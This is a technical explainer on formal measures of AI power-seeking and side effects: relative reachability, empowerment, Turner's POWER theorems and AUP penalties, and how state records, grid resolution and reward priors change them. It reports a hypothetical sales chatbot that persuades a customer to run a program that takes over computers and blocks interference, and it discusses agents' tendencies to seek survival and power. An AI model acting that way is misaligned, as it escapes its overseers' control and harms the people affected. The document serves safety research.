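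With either kind, two pasts that have diverged never lead to the same state again. The state diagram becomes a tree, so an agent that leaves the baseline can no longer reach any of the states that would have followed from it. In the lamp example with the smashing action, run over ten steps with the record of observations as the state, there are 4,083 possible records, counting the starting one, and 2,036 of them remain reachable after one step of waiting. Pressing the switch instead of waiting makes all 2,036 unreachable, and so does smashing the lamp, so both actions get a relative reachability penalty of 0.50. The size of the penalty depends on when the agent leaves the baseline, not on what it does.

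Switching the lamp off again doesn't bring the penalty back to 0, because the record still includes the time it was on. The penalty falls to 0.25 after the second step, but only because the baseline has fewer futures left, and an agent that has smashed the lamp gets the same reduction. The same-time baseline therefore can't register recovery when the state includes a record, although it could with a clock.

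Krakovna and colleagues also tried a version of relative reachability that penalizes gains as well as losses. When the state includes a record of the past, this version wrongly penalizes pressing the switch more than smashing the lamp. Pressing the switch opens a new branch of 2,036 records, which raises the penalty to nearly 1. Smashing the lamp opens a single path of ten records, so its penalty stays at about 0.50.

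Empowerment depends on whether the sensor shows the record. If it doesn't, nothing changes. If the sensor reads the record of actions, every sequence of n actions produces a different reading, and with |A| actions available at each step,

E_n(s) = log₂ |A|ⁿ = n log₂ |A|

in every state. At the fork, ten-step empowerment is 10 bits at the start and also 10 bits in L, where the agent can change nothing except the record. A slippery floor makes no difference, because the record shows what the agent tried to do. If the sensor reads the record of observations instead, the start has 1 bit and L has 0, as before.

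The formula assumes that every action is available in every state. In chess, the legal moves depend on the position, so a trapped player has fewer moves to record. Beal and Smith gave a chess program random scores for the positions it looked ahead to. Versions that searched deeper still beat shallower ones, apparently because they tended to choose moves that left their pieces more mobile. With random scores, a branch that contains more final positions is more likely to contain the highest-scoring one. A complete record of the moves wouldn't remove this difference, because the player with more legal moves also has more possible records.

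### The unread blog

A critic of POWER who writes under the name Ofer based an objection on such records. Suppose a student describes every action they take in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, so the diagram becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Ofer argued that if each state has its own independent random reward, every state has the same POWER, and the measure no longer matches anyone's idea of power.

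This is correct for an infinite tree, because every state has an identical tree below it, with rewards drawn in the same way. The expected optimal value is therefore the same at every state. For two actions and γ close to 1, it is about 0.82, the highest average reward per step that any path through the tree achieves. This exceeds 2/3 because an agent that looks ahead can choose among a rapidly growing number of paths.

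Ofer also applied the argument to finite trees in which the agent stays for ever in the last state it reaches, but there it holds only between states at the same depth. With γ close to 1, POWER is the expected value of the best end state the agent can still reach. In a ten-step tree with two actions, that is 1,024/1,025 at the start, 32/33 with five steps to go, 2/3 with one step to go and 1/2 at the end. POWER therefore falls with depth, even if the student is gaining money and friends. It still can't favour one action over another from the same state, because both lead to the same depth.

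The table shows what each addition does when the sensor shows the full state, every state has an independent reward, and γ is close to 1. The clock and the records continue indefinitely, and the lamp has only its original two actions.

| Score | Nothing added | Clock | Record of observations | Record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step empowerment, start of the fork | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10 bits |
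| Ten-step empowerment, L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 bits |
| Ten-step empowerment, lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| POWER, start of the fork | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| POWER, L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| POWER, lamp | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Turner first answered that odd modelling choices can make POWER give odd results, and that what matters is whether its conclusions hold under plausible ones. Ofer replied that the problem can arise without an odd choice. If the state lists the position of every atom in a world like ours, whatever the agent does leaves some trace in it. If the dynamics are also deterministic and reversible, the agent's whole sequence of actions can usually be worked out from the present state, so the state contains a record of the past even if nobody added one to the model.

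Turner pointed out that the blog continues to log the agent's choices even after the agent is blown up, whereas a destroyed robot can't influence the camera's footage. The destroyed robot's branch of the tree therefore shrinks to a single path, and POWER is again higher for a robot that stays intact. Ofer came to agree that the diagram is never a regular tree if the agent can lose its influence on the world, and that POWER may work well in such cases, including many gridworlds.

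The remaining case is an agent whose actions always take effect. Ofer's example was a sales chatbot whose text appears somewhere in the world at every step, whatever happens there. Turner accepted that POWER is constant in this model and argued that it should be, because nothing in the world can increase or reduce the chatbot's ability to produce text. The model has the same structure as one in which an agent only writes a string into slot 1, then slot 2, and so on. Nobody would expect most goals in that model to favour one string over another, and relabelling the slots as atoms doesn't change that.

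Ofer was considering one particular goal, maximizing the money that customers pay. An optimal chatbot with this goal might well persuade a customer to run a program that takes over other computers and prevents anyone from interfering. Turner didn't deny this, but replied that a tendency has to hold for most goals, and that we can't infer this from one reward function.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different sets of goals. Turner's comparison with the slots works if all assignments of reward to the tree are equally likely, since then only the shape of the tree matters. Ofer wanted to weight goals by how likely an AI is to have them, which would favour goals with short descriptions. "Maximise payments" is short to state in a model that describes the world and very long in one that only lists strings, so the two models are not interchangeable under that weighting.

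Turner also noted that adding the blog to the state leaves optimal behaviour unchanged if the modeller keeps the old goals, so that each reward depends only on the student's situation. The scores change only if the modeller draws a separate reward for every version of the blog. Ofer's objection is therefore strongest when a detailed state is combined with independent rewards, and both Turner and Ofer came to treat the choice of goals as the open question.

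### Goals that depend on the whole history

The goals discussed so far assign a reward to each state. Turner later studied what happens when an agent cares about its whole history, and found that this depends on whether the history includes the agent's actions.

In Turner's example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels for 50 steps. At each step it chooses one of the 10,000 pixels to flip. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and none of its later choices affects what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it keeps control.

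Suppose the agent's utility depends only on the sequence of images. After flipping pixel 1, it can obtain only one sequence. After flipping pixel 2, it has 49 more choices, each among 10,000 pixels, which gives 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ sequences. If we shuffle the values of any utility function among the sequences, as in the theorems about reward functions, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 shuffled versions favour pixel 2 or are indifferent. If flipping pixel 1 restricted the agent to two pixels from then on instead of killing it, the agent would have 2⁴⁹ sequences left, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, and flipping pixel 2 would still give it more than 10¹⁸¹ times as many.

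If the utility depends on the sequence of images and actions together, each sequence of choices counts as a different history, even after the agent dies. The dead agent still chooses a pixel at every step, though its choices have no effect. Each branch therefore contains 10¹⁹⁶ histories. Swapping the two branches' histories turns every utility function that prefers pixel 2 into one that prefers pixel 1, and vice versa, so exactly as many shuffled versions prefer death as prefer survival. Turner describes the typical optimal behaviour for such goals as random twitching.

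A small change to the sensor is enough to move from the first result to the second. Turner notes that a goal over actions and observations becomes a goal over observations alone if each observation includes the previous action. If a corner of the image showed the agent's last choice, even after its death, the near-certain preference for survival would vanish. For the same reason, Turner applies the second result to a fully observed world with reversible dynamics, since every sequence of actions leaves the world in a different state. The first result may still apply to an agent that sees only part of such a world.

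Rewards attached to states give a weaker tendency towards survival than goals over sequences of images. Turner shrinks the image to four pixels and includes the time and the agent's survival in the state, with the last image lasting forever. A surviving agent then has 4⁴⁹ possible sequences of images, about 3 × 10²⁹, but at most 16 possible last images, and only the last image affects its long-run average reward. Turner concludes that 16 out of 17 shuffled reward functions favour survival. The figure should be 8 out of 9 if the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, because the starting image and the time then determine whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, which puts half of the 16 images out of reach.

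The counting argument also requires the two branches to be comparable when outcomes are random. A reader gave the example of flipping pixel 1 to turn on one of two coloured lights at random, or flipping pixel 2 to turn on one of three. Shuffling the histories can't turn a lottery over two of them into a lottery over three, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Turner agreed. In 2023 Turner wrote that the results were mathematically correct but had no practical bearing on AI safety, because trained systems don't follow optimal policies and a reward function used in training is not the same as a goal.

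## Choosing a grid or noise level in continuous state spaces

A robot's position, speed or joint angle can take any value in a range, so the modeller has to decide the smallest difference between two values that counts. Without that decision, empowerment is usually infinite, and POWER can be almost the same in every state.

### Why a perfect dial carries infinitely many bits

Suppose an agent can turn a dial to any position between 0 and 1, and its sensor shows the position exactly. If the agent uses ten positions, the dial carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A thousand positions carry about 10 bits and a million carry about 20. Nothing limits the number of positions, so the channel capacity is infinite. With an exact sensor, empowerment is infinite in every state from which the agent can vary the reading continuously, so it can't rank these states.

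Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, explain this with *differential entropy*, which extends entropy to continuous variables:

h(Y) = −∫ f(y) log₂ f(y) dy,

where f is the probability density of Y. If Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length L, then h(Y) = log₂ L. This is 0 bits for a range of length 1 and −10 bits for a range of length 1/1,024. When the action fixes the reading exactly, the range shrinks to nothing and the differential entropy falls to minus infinity. Mutual information subtracts this term, so it becomes infinite.

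An agent with a finite list of actions has finite empowerment, but the score may still be useless for comparing states. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, note that if every action leads to a different state, empowerment always takes its maximum value. In a deterministic simulation with continuous states, actions usually do lead to different states, even if those states differ only in the tenth decimal place.

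Modellers usually fix this with a grid or with noise. A grid divides the range into cells and treats all readings in one cell as the same. Its edges can create differences that aren't in the world. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while a grid rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 and 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference is an artefact unless the agent's real sensor rounds this way. If we slide the grid along the line, an edge falls between the two outcomes in 40% of grid positions, so the average score is 0.4 bits at both points.

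Adding sensor noise, unlike using a grid, creates no cell boundaries. The noise makes nearby outcomes overlap, so the agent can't reliably signal with differences much smaller than the noise. But if the agent's actions are unlimited, it could space its outcomes so far apart that the noise no longer matters, so the modeller must also limit the range or power of the actions to keep empowerment finite.

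### The formula for small noise

Suppose each action a leads to a definite outcome g(a), and the sensor adds Gaussian noise W with standard deviation σ. We can then derive the capacity in four steps.

1. The reading is Y = g(a) + W, and the mutual information is h(Y) − h(Y | A).
2. For someone who knows the action, only the noise is uncertain. Gaussian noise has a differential entropy of log₂(σ√(2πe)), whatever the action, so this is the value of h(Y | A).
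3. If σ is small compared with the range of outcomes, the noise hardly changes the spread of the readings, so h(Y) is close to the entropy of g(a).
4. That entropy is largest when the outcomes are spread evenly over everything the agent can reach. For a reachable range of length L, it is log₂ L.

The capacity is therefore approximately

E ≈ log₂ L − log₂(σ√(2πe)) = log₂(L / 4.13σ).

With σ = 0.01, a range of length 1 gives 4.6 bits and a range of length 2 gives 5.6. Small noise thus works like a grid with cells 4.13σ wide. In n dimensions, the reachable volume V replaces the length L, and each dimension contributes a factor of 4.13σ to the denominator, which gives log₂(V / (4.13σ)ⁿ).

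Daubt and Redder write this relation as an equality, but by step 3 it is exact only as the noise approaches zero. When the range is shorter than 4.13σ, the formula gives a negative number, but a capacity cannot be negative. Daubt and Redder then drop the noise term because it is the same in every state, and define the empowerment of a deterministic agent as the logarithm of the reachable volume.

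If the noise level σ is the same everywhere, dropping the σ term doesn't change how states rank, because halving σ adds 1 bit per dimension to every score. If worse lighting makes σ four times as large in one place, states there lose 2 bits per dimension, so dropping the term can change the ranking.

The states must also give the agent control over the same number of dimensions. Suppose a trolley runs on a straight rail 1 km long, one cart can go anywhere in a yard 10 m square, and another anywhere in a shed 2 m square. The table gives each vehicle's empowerment in bits on four square grids, assuming it has enough time to reach any cell in its area.

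| Vehicle | 1 m cells | 10 cm cells | 1 cm cells | 1 mm cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley on the rail | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| Cart in the yard | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| Cart in the shed | 2.0 | 8.6 | 15.3 | 21.9 |

Making the cells ten times narrower gives the trolley ten times as many cells and each cart a hundred times as many. The trolley ranks first with 1 m cells, ties with the cart in the yard at 10 cm, and ranks last at 1 mm. The cart in the yard scores 4.6 bits higher than the cart in the shed on every grid.

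Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum when they changed the power available to its motor. Their method treats each direction the agent can control as a separate channel, which contributes ½ log₂(1 + gain × power) bits when the noise has a variance of 1. Suppose a robot arm can move its hand in one direction with a gain of 4 in one posture, and in two directions with a gain of 2 each in another. With a total power of 0.5, split evenly when there are two directions, the one-direction posture scores 0.79 bits and the two-direction posture 0.58. With a total power of 10, the scores are 2.68 and 3.46 bits. The two-direction posture scores higher whenever the total power exceeds 2. Only the ratio of power to noise matters, so reducing the noise has the same effect as strengthening the motor.

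### One range measured on two scales

Even when two states control the same single dimension, which one has more empowerment can depend on the scale. Suppose a tone generator has a low setting that can produce any frequency from 1 to 2 kHz and a high setting that can produce any from 10 to 12 kHz. On a grid of 100 Hz cells, the low setting reaches 10 cells and the high setting reaches 20, so the high setting has 1 bit more empowerment.

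Now suppose the modeller uses a logarithmic scale, as musicians do with pitch. The low setting covers an octave, or 12 semitones, and the high setting only log₂(12/10) = 0.26 octaves, or about 3 semitones. With equal cells on this scale, the low setting reaches 3.8 times as many cells, so its empowerment is higher by log₂ 3.8, or about 1.9 bits.

This result is consistent with the earlier proof that one-to-one relabelling preserves empowerment, even though taking a logarithm is a one-to-one relabelling. The proof keeps the table of probabilities the same, whereas the modeller changed the table by laying down a new grid after changing the scale. If the modeller had carried the old cells over to the new scale, they would have become narrower at high frequencies, and the high setting would still lead by 1 bit.

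The same applies to noise. An error of 10 Hz is 1% of 1 kHz but only 0.1% of 10 kHz, so constant noise in hertz becomes uneven noise on the logarithmic scale. A more general formula handles uneven noise. *Capacity Analysis of Molecular Communications with Ratio Shift Keying Modulation* (2022), a study of signalling with chemicals, gives it in its analysis of channel capacity:

C ≈ log₂( (1/√(2πe)) ∫ √J(x) dx ),

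where J(x), the Fisher information, measures how sharply the distribution of readings changes as the signal x changes. For small Gaussian noise it is approximately 1/σ², so the integral measures the range in units of the local noise. Stretching the scale stretches the range and the noise together and leaves the integral unchanged. The best pattern of signals in this limit is the Jeffreys prior, which, as *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling* (2025) notes, statisticians designed to be invariant under changes of coordinates.

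Mathematics alone therefore gives no reason to prefer hertz or octaves, but a real sensor can. A frequency counter with a fixed error in hertz supports a grid evenly spaced in hertz, and a listener who can just distinguish a fixed fraction of a semitone supports a logarithmic one. If a modeller adds noise only to make the score finite, the ranking depends on whichever units the simulator happened to use.

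Rescaling a coordinate, such as from metres to centimetres, is less harmful than taking its logarithm. If the noise keeps the same numerical value, this change adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of empowerment for each rescaled dimension the agent controls. In the small-noise limit, all states with control over the same rescaled dimensions gain equally. But if a trolley moves only sideways and a lift moves only vertically, measuring only height in centimetres adds 6.6 bits to the lift's empowerment and nothing to the trolley's.

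### POWER on ever finer grids

If each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1] and the discount rate is close to 1, an agent that can settle in any of m cells has a POWER of about m/(m + 1). Refining the grid increases m, so the POWER of every state that offers any continuous choice approaches 1.

| Cell width | POWER in the shed | POWER in the yard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
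| 1 m | 0.80 | 0.990 | 0.19 |
| 10 cm | 0.9975 | 0.9999 | 0.0024 |
| 1 cm | 0.999975 | 0.999999 | 0.000024 |

The yard always has higher POWER than the shed, and the score still determines the cell count m, since −log₂(1 − POWER) = log₂(m + 1). But as the grid gets finer, the difference in POWER becomes too small to influence a decision that also involves costs. If the cart in the yard fences itself into a corner the size of the shed, the expected AUP penalty per step equals this difference, so it falls from 0.19 to 0.000024. A designer who refines the grid for accuracy would therefore remove almost the whole penalty. Exact relative reachability does better, because the cart loses 96% of the cells at every cell width in the table.

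Other reward priors give different limits as the grid gets finer. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) uses *white noise* rewards, for which the total reward over any region is Gaussian with a variance equal to the region's size. White noise has no built-in length scale, but the average reward within a cell varies more as the cell shrinks. If the whole space has size 1, the expected average reward in the best cell is about 25 with 100 cells and about 385 with 10,000. POWER would therefore grow without limit for an agent that can stay in the best cell.

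The same paper considers a reward of 1 at a single exact point. An agent with random motion usually has no chance of hitting that point exactly, so all values are 0 unless the reward is scaled up, which the paper does to keep the values meaningful. Refining the grid can thus make the average optimal value approach 1, infinity or 0, depending on the prior.

Rewards that vary smoothly avoid all three limits. For example, suppose a corridor has posts 1 m apart, each with an independent uniform reward, and the reward changes linearly between neighbouring posts. The highest reward in any stretch that begins and ends at a post is then at one of the posts. A 1 m stretch has two posts and a POWER of 2/3, while a 4 m stretch has five posts and a POWER of 5/6. Refining the grid between the posts doesn't change either score.

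But the spacing of the posts now does the work of the cell width. With posts every 50 cm, the scores rise to 3/4 and 9/10. The scale matters too. If the tone generator has a post at every whole kilohertz, the low setting has two posts and the high setting three, for POWER scores of 0.67 and 0.75. With posts a semitone apart, starting at 1 kHz, the scores are about 0.93 and 0.80, and the order reverses. A length scale is still easier to defend than an arbitrary grid, because it makes a claim about goals: that few of them distinguish between points closer together than this. (Rewards on a few named features, such as whether a vase is intact, make a similar claim without using distances.)

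Some methods contain a reward prior that their users may not have chosen. Successor features predict where a policy leads, so that a program can quickly find a good policy for a new reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) proves that a standard step in this method, projecting the reward onto the features, is optimal on average under an implicit white noise prior. It also derives versions for other Gaussian priors. Anyone using such a method to estimate POWER would need to check which prior the training assumed.

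### Reachability with a distance between states

Exact reachability also breaks down when motion is noisy, because the chance of hitting any particular point is usually zero. Every state would then be equally unreachable from everywhere else, and relative reachability would register almost no loss when a door closes. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues define a version for large state spaces that gives partial credit for getting close:

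reach(x, y) = max over policies of Σ (1 − γ) γᵗ E[exp(−δ(sₜ, y))].

Here sₜ is the agent's state after t steps, and δ is a distance chosen by the designer. The exponential is 1 when the agent is at y and falls towards 0 as its distance from y grows. As γ approaches 1, the formula gives the closeness to y that the agent can maintain in the long run. If δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, the formula reduces to exact reachability, assuming the agent can stay at y once it arrives.

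Suppose a gate shuts halfway along a 10 m corridor and traps the agent in one half. Let δ be distance divided by a length scale ℓ, and let the penalty be the loss of undiscounted reachability, averaged evenly over the corridor. The penalty is 0.49 when ℓ is 10 cm, 0.40 when it is 1 m, 0.11 when it is 10 m and 0.01 when it is 100 m. It is small for large ℓ because the agent's side of the gate then counts as almost the same place as the far end of the blocked half.

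The distance also determines which changes matter. If a room with a broken vase is at a distance of 0.1 from the same room with the vase intact, breaking the vase reduces the reachability of the intact room from 1 to 0.90. At a distance of 3, reachability falls to 0.05. A distance based on camera pixels might put the two rooms very close together, because a vase occupies only a small part of the image. The penalty would still be well defined in continuous space, but it would be very small for the damage it was meant to prevent.

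Setting the distance between duplicate states to zero can merge them, but it doesn't correct their weights. In one version of the fork with a do-nothing action, the two right-hand rooms differ only in wallpaper and lock behind the agent. If the distance between these rooms is zero, an agent in the blue room no longer loses the green one, and the penalty for going right falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The penalty for going left stays at 0.75, because the average still counts the two right-hand rooms separately. In a continuous space, the designer also has to choose how much weight each region gets. The penalty for losing the tone generator's high setting is twice the penalty for losing its low setting if the weights are even in hertz, but only about a quarter of it if they are even in octaves.

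Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld experiments use exact reachability, so they don't test how well a distance works in practice. Ji and colleagues suggest a different distance, based on time, which is well defined in continuous spaces and reduces to the expected number of steps in discrete ones. Because it comes from the dynamics, stretching the coordinates shouldn't change it, although it still depends on how fast the agent can move.

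### What researchers choose in practice

Published estimates of empowerment in continuous systems use quite different settings. The acrobot in the table is a two-link robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar.

| Work and system | What limits the resolution | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, pendulum | Noise variance of 0.01 in angle and speed | 3 actions |
| Jung and colleagues, bicycle | Noise variance of 0.001 in all four variables | 3 actions, each held for 4 simulation steps |
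| Jung and colleagues, acrobot | Noise variance of 0.01 in all four variables | 5 actions, each held for 4 simulation steps |
| *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, linked pendulums | Noise on a sensor for angle, with a power limit | 1.3 seconds |
| Daubt and Redder, drone | A constant that multiplies the reachable volume | 1 second |

Jung and colleagues knew of no better way to set the noise, horizon and step size than trial and error, and they used the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. If the noise is too small, empowerment is near its maximum everywhere, and if it is too large, the effects of different actions become hard to tell apart. Their agents swung up and balanced the pendulum, kept the bicycle upright and put the acrobot into a handstand without any external reward. These results are good evidence that suitable settings exist,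 but weaker evidence that empowerment would lead agents to these goals with settings chosen in advance.

A noise variance of 0.01 in the pendulum's angle means a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If the simulator had measured angles in degrees and kept the variance at 0.01, the standard deviation would have been 57 times smaller. The 125 action sequences would then have been easier to distinguish, and many more states might have had empowerment close to the maximum of log₂ 125, or about 7 bits.

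The bicycle experiment also shows how estimation errors can look like real differences. The agent balanced a bicycle that started upright and tipping one way at 20 degrees per second, but not one tipping the other way at the same speed. The two situations are mirror images, so they should have the same empowerment. The difference disappeared when the empowerment estimate used more random samples.

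Salge and colleagues varied the pendulum's power limit and the length of the time step. The upright position had high empowerment at every setting. At higher power, the hanging position also became a local maximum, because a strong motor can drive the pendulum from there to any state required. A pendulum that started hanging then stayed there instead of swinging up to balance.

Daubt and Redder suggest setting the horizon to the longest time the vehicle could need to stop from full speed. A much longer horizon might make every sampled path end in a collision, and a much shorter one gives little information. They multiply the agent's task reward by log(cV), where V is the volume the agent can reach without a collision and c is a safety coefficient. The logarithm is zero when V equals 1/c, so 1/c is in effect the size of a cell.

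Daubt and Redder tested three values of c on 100 maps each. The drone succeeded on 89% of maps with c = 10, 92% with c = 1 and 99% with c = 0.5, compared with 82% for an agent trained on the task reward alone. The added constant changed the trained behaviour because the score multiplies another reward, although adding a constant to every score can't change how states rank. Switching from metres to centimetres would have a similar effect, since it multiplies a volume by a million. They reported no significance tests and didn't vary the horizon.

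The horizon can matter as much as the noise. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a door joins two halves of a room. With a discount rate of 0.5, empowerment was highest in the centre of each half, but with 0.95 the peak shifted with the position of the door. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out that with a long enough horizon, an agent may be able to reach almost any state from anywhere, so all states score about the same. It proposes adding up empowerment over several horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. This still requires choosing how quickly the weights fall, although the paper presents it as removing the need to choose a horizon.

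### Setting the resolution and testing it

Takahashi and Hayashi require a single, reported resolution. This makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show that the resolution is sensible or that the ranking would be the same at another resolution. The following procedure addresses both questions.

1. Choose a tolerance for each variable from the task or the hardware, before computing any scores. For a cart that has to dock, this might be 5 cm in position and 10 degrees in direction. If the tolerance is a percentage, use a logarithmic scale.
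2. Set the cell width or the noise from those tolerances. With small Gaussian noise, σ is the desired cell width divided by 4.13. For POWER, use the tolerance as the length scale of the rewards, and for reachability, as the length scale of the distance.
3. Choose the horizon from a physical time, such as the time the vehicle needs to stop or the time until someone can intervene.
4. Check that the scores are not all near zero or near the logarithm of the number of action sequences. In either case, the resolution and the action list don't suit each other.
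5. Check the estimate itself. Slide the grid by half a cell, compare states that are mirror images, and increase the number of samples. Too few samples per cell can make empowerment look higher than it is. If the cells adapt to the data, fix them once for all states.
6. Make the tolerance several times larger and smaller, and repeat the calculation with any other scale that a reasonable modeller might use. Do the same for the horizon and the power limit.
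7. Report the scores at the chosen settings, along with which rankings held throughout and where the others reversed.

One would report that the cart in the yard ranks above the cart in the shed at every cell width from 1 m to 1 mm, and that the trolley ranks above the cart in the yard only when the cells are wider than 10 cm. The trolley has more useful destinations if the job is to deliver pallets to within a metre, but the cart in the yard has more if the job is to place parts to within a centimetre.

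## Choosing the goals to average over

Whether the trolley or the cart has more useful destinations depends on the job. POWER and the AUP penalty average over many goals rather than using one job, so the modeller has to choose which goals to include and how likely each one is. Most of the calculations so far gave every state its own independent random reward. This turns the list of states into a set of assumptions about the agent's goals, even though it seems neutral for a modeller who knows nothing about them.

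Suppose the modeller splits the right-hand room at the fork into two states, one with blue wallpaper and one with green, and draws their rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The two rewards differ by more than 0.1 in 81% of cases, so by adding wallpaper to the list of states, the modeller has assumed that it matters noticeably for most goals. With eight wallpapers, there is a 57% chance that at least one right-hand room has a reward above 0.9, compared with 10% for L, even though the modeller has learned nothing new about the agent.

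### The partition problem

The *principle of indifference* is the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. This works well for a die, because everyone counts its faces in the same way. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the principle can give several answers to the same question. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

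- If we pick both ends of the chord at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the chord is long enough only if the other end lands on the opposite third of the circle.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to lie in a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

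One method treats all positions on the rim equally, another all distances from the centre, and the third all areas. The phrase "a random chord" doesn't specify which method to use.

The same difficulty arises with a finite list, where philosophers call it the partition problem. If each listed end state at the fork is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that the favourite is on the right is 1/2 before the wallpaper split and 2/3 after it. Unless ties are common, no single prior can treat the end states equally in both lists.

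Turner's Pac-Man argument only partly helps, because a machine's inputs can determine which list of states to use but not whether its goals treat those states as unrelated.

### Rewards on features

Designers rarely set a separate reward for each state. Turner later made this point about the power-seeking theorems: Pac-Man gains points by eating dots, a football program gains them by scoring, and nobody could specify a trillion unrelated rewards for a trillion states. Designers reward *features*, which are properties that many states can share. The simplest reward of this kind is a weighted sum,

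r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₘφₘ(s),

where φ₁(s) records how much of feature 1 is present in state s, and w₁ is the weight a goal gives to that feature. The modeller then needs a prior over m weights, however many states there are.

Turner worked through a small grid where the agent can go left or right. On the left are two cells, one empty and one with a triangle. On the right are three cells, one empty, one with a circle and one with a star. The agent can stay in any cell, and only its long-run average reward matters.

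When each cell has its own reward, the right-hand side has three end states and the left-hand side has two, so Turner's theorem guarantees that at least half of reward functions favour going right. If the rewards are independent and we exclude cases where the agent does best by staying at the start, the exact share is 3/5.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape in the cell. The agent can get a triangle on the left, and a circle or a star on the right. Turner's guarantee rises to 2/3, because two of the three shapes are on the right. If all the weights are negative, the agent stays in an empty cell to avoid every shape and has no reason to prefer either side.

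Other features give other counts for the same grid. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a shape has straight edges or is round. The agent can find straight-edged shapes on both sides, but a round shape only on the right. If round shapes have the higher weight, it goes right; otherwise it is indifferent. If the only feature is whether the cell contains a shape, the agent is always indifferent.

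| What the reward can depend on | Favour right | Favour left | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact cell | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Triangle, circle or star | 67% | 33% | 0 |
| Straight-edged or round | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Any shape or none | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The table assumes independent weights between 0 and 1. Features can strengthen a tendency or remove it. In another of Turner's examples, rewards on separate states favour survival over death by at least 1,000 to 1, but rewards that depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead favour each equally often. The partition problem remains, because someone has to decide whether "alive" is one feature or many.

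The range of the weights matters too. Turner also used a cell's coordinates as its features. In one grid, going up leads only to (0, 1), but going right can lead to (1, 0) and beyond. Swapping the two weights turns any goal that favours up into one that favours right, so at least half of the goals favour right. In a second grid, the left path leads through (−1, 0) to (−1, −1) and the right path through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Every goal favours right if the weights are positive and left if they are negative. Swapping the weights doesn't change this, so Turner's theorems guarantee nothing about this grid.

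Turner found a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. For example, swapping the triangle and circle cells and then reading off the shapes gives the same result as reading off the shapes and then swapping the labels "triangle" and "circle". When the two orders agree in this way, the theorems apply to feature weights. They don't agree in the second coordinate grid, because swapping its two sides turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1), which no swap of the labels x and y can do.

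The effect of negative weights also depends on the environment. Turner considered an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. With negative weights, the agent learns to throw its resources away and then has no further use for power. A reader replied that in a game with larger starting stocks, an opponent might interfere with the agent's attempts to discard them, so the agent could do better by crippling the opponent first. Turner agreed that some games would work this way, but not the standard one.

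Features also let the modeller set how much a detail matters. Suppose a room's reward is the sum of a random number between 0 and 1 for the room itself and a random number between 0 and c for its wallpaper. L has one wallpaper, and the agent can choose among eight on the right. With c = 1, going right is better for about 77% of goals, compared with 89% under fully independent rewards. With c = 0.1, the share is about 54%, and adding more wallpapers can't raise it above 55%. The modeller still has to choose c, but can defend that choice as a claim about goals.

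### What "most reward functions" means

The power-seeking theorems seem to avoid the need for a prior, because they hold for every reward function. They work by counting permutations. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with three outcomes for Pac-Man: being caught by a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose a goal gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign the numbers to the outcomes, and together they form the goal's *orbit*. Being caught by the ghost has a utility of 10 in two of these assignments, and eating one of the fruits does in the other four.

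In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. "Most" goals favour B over A, by a factor of n, if every orbit satisfies

(number of variants that favour B) ≥ n × (number of variants that favour A).

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Turner, Smith and colleagues used n = 1 in their original theorems and permuted all the states in the model. They applied the same idea to whole reward priors by comparing each prior with the versions produced by permuting the states.

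This count requires a list of outcomes, though nobody has to choose the specific utilities 10, 5 and 0. Suppose the model records which of four ghosts caught Pac-Man, and the agent can choose the ghost. The list then has six outcomes, four deaths and two fruits. A goal that gives each outcome a different utility has 720 variants. A death has the highest utility in 480 of them, so variants that favour dying outnumber those that favour a fruit by two to one.

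Counting every variant equally also applies the principle of indifference, within each orbit. Suppose a building has ten rooms upstairs and ten downstairs, and a goal gives a reward of 1 for being upstairs and 0 for being downstairs. This goal has 184,756 variants, one for each way to place ten 1s among the twenty rooms, and only two depend on the floor alone. Each of the others rewards an arbitrary mix of rooms from both floors, yet counts as much as "be upstairs".

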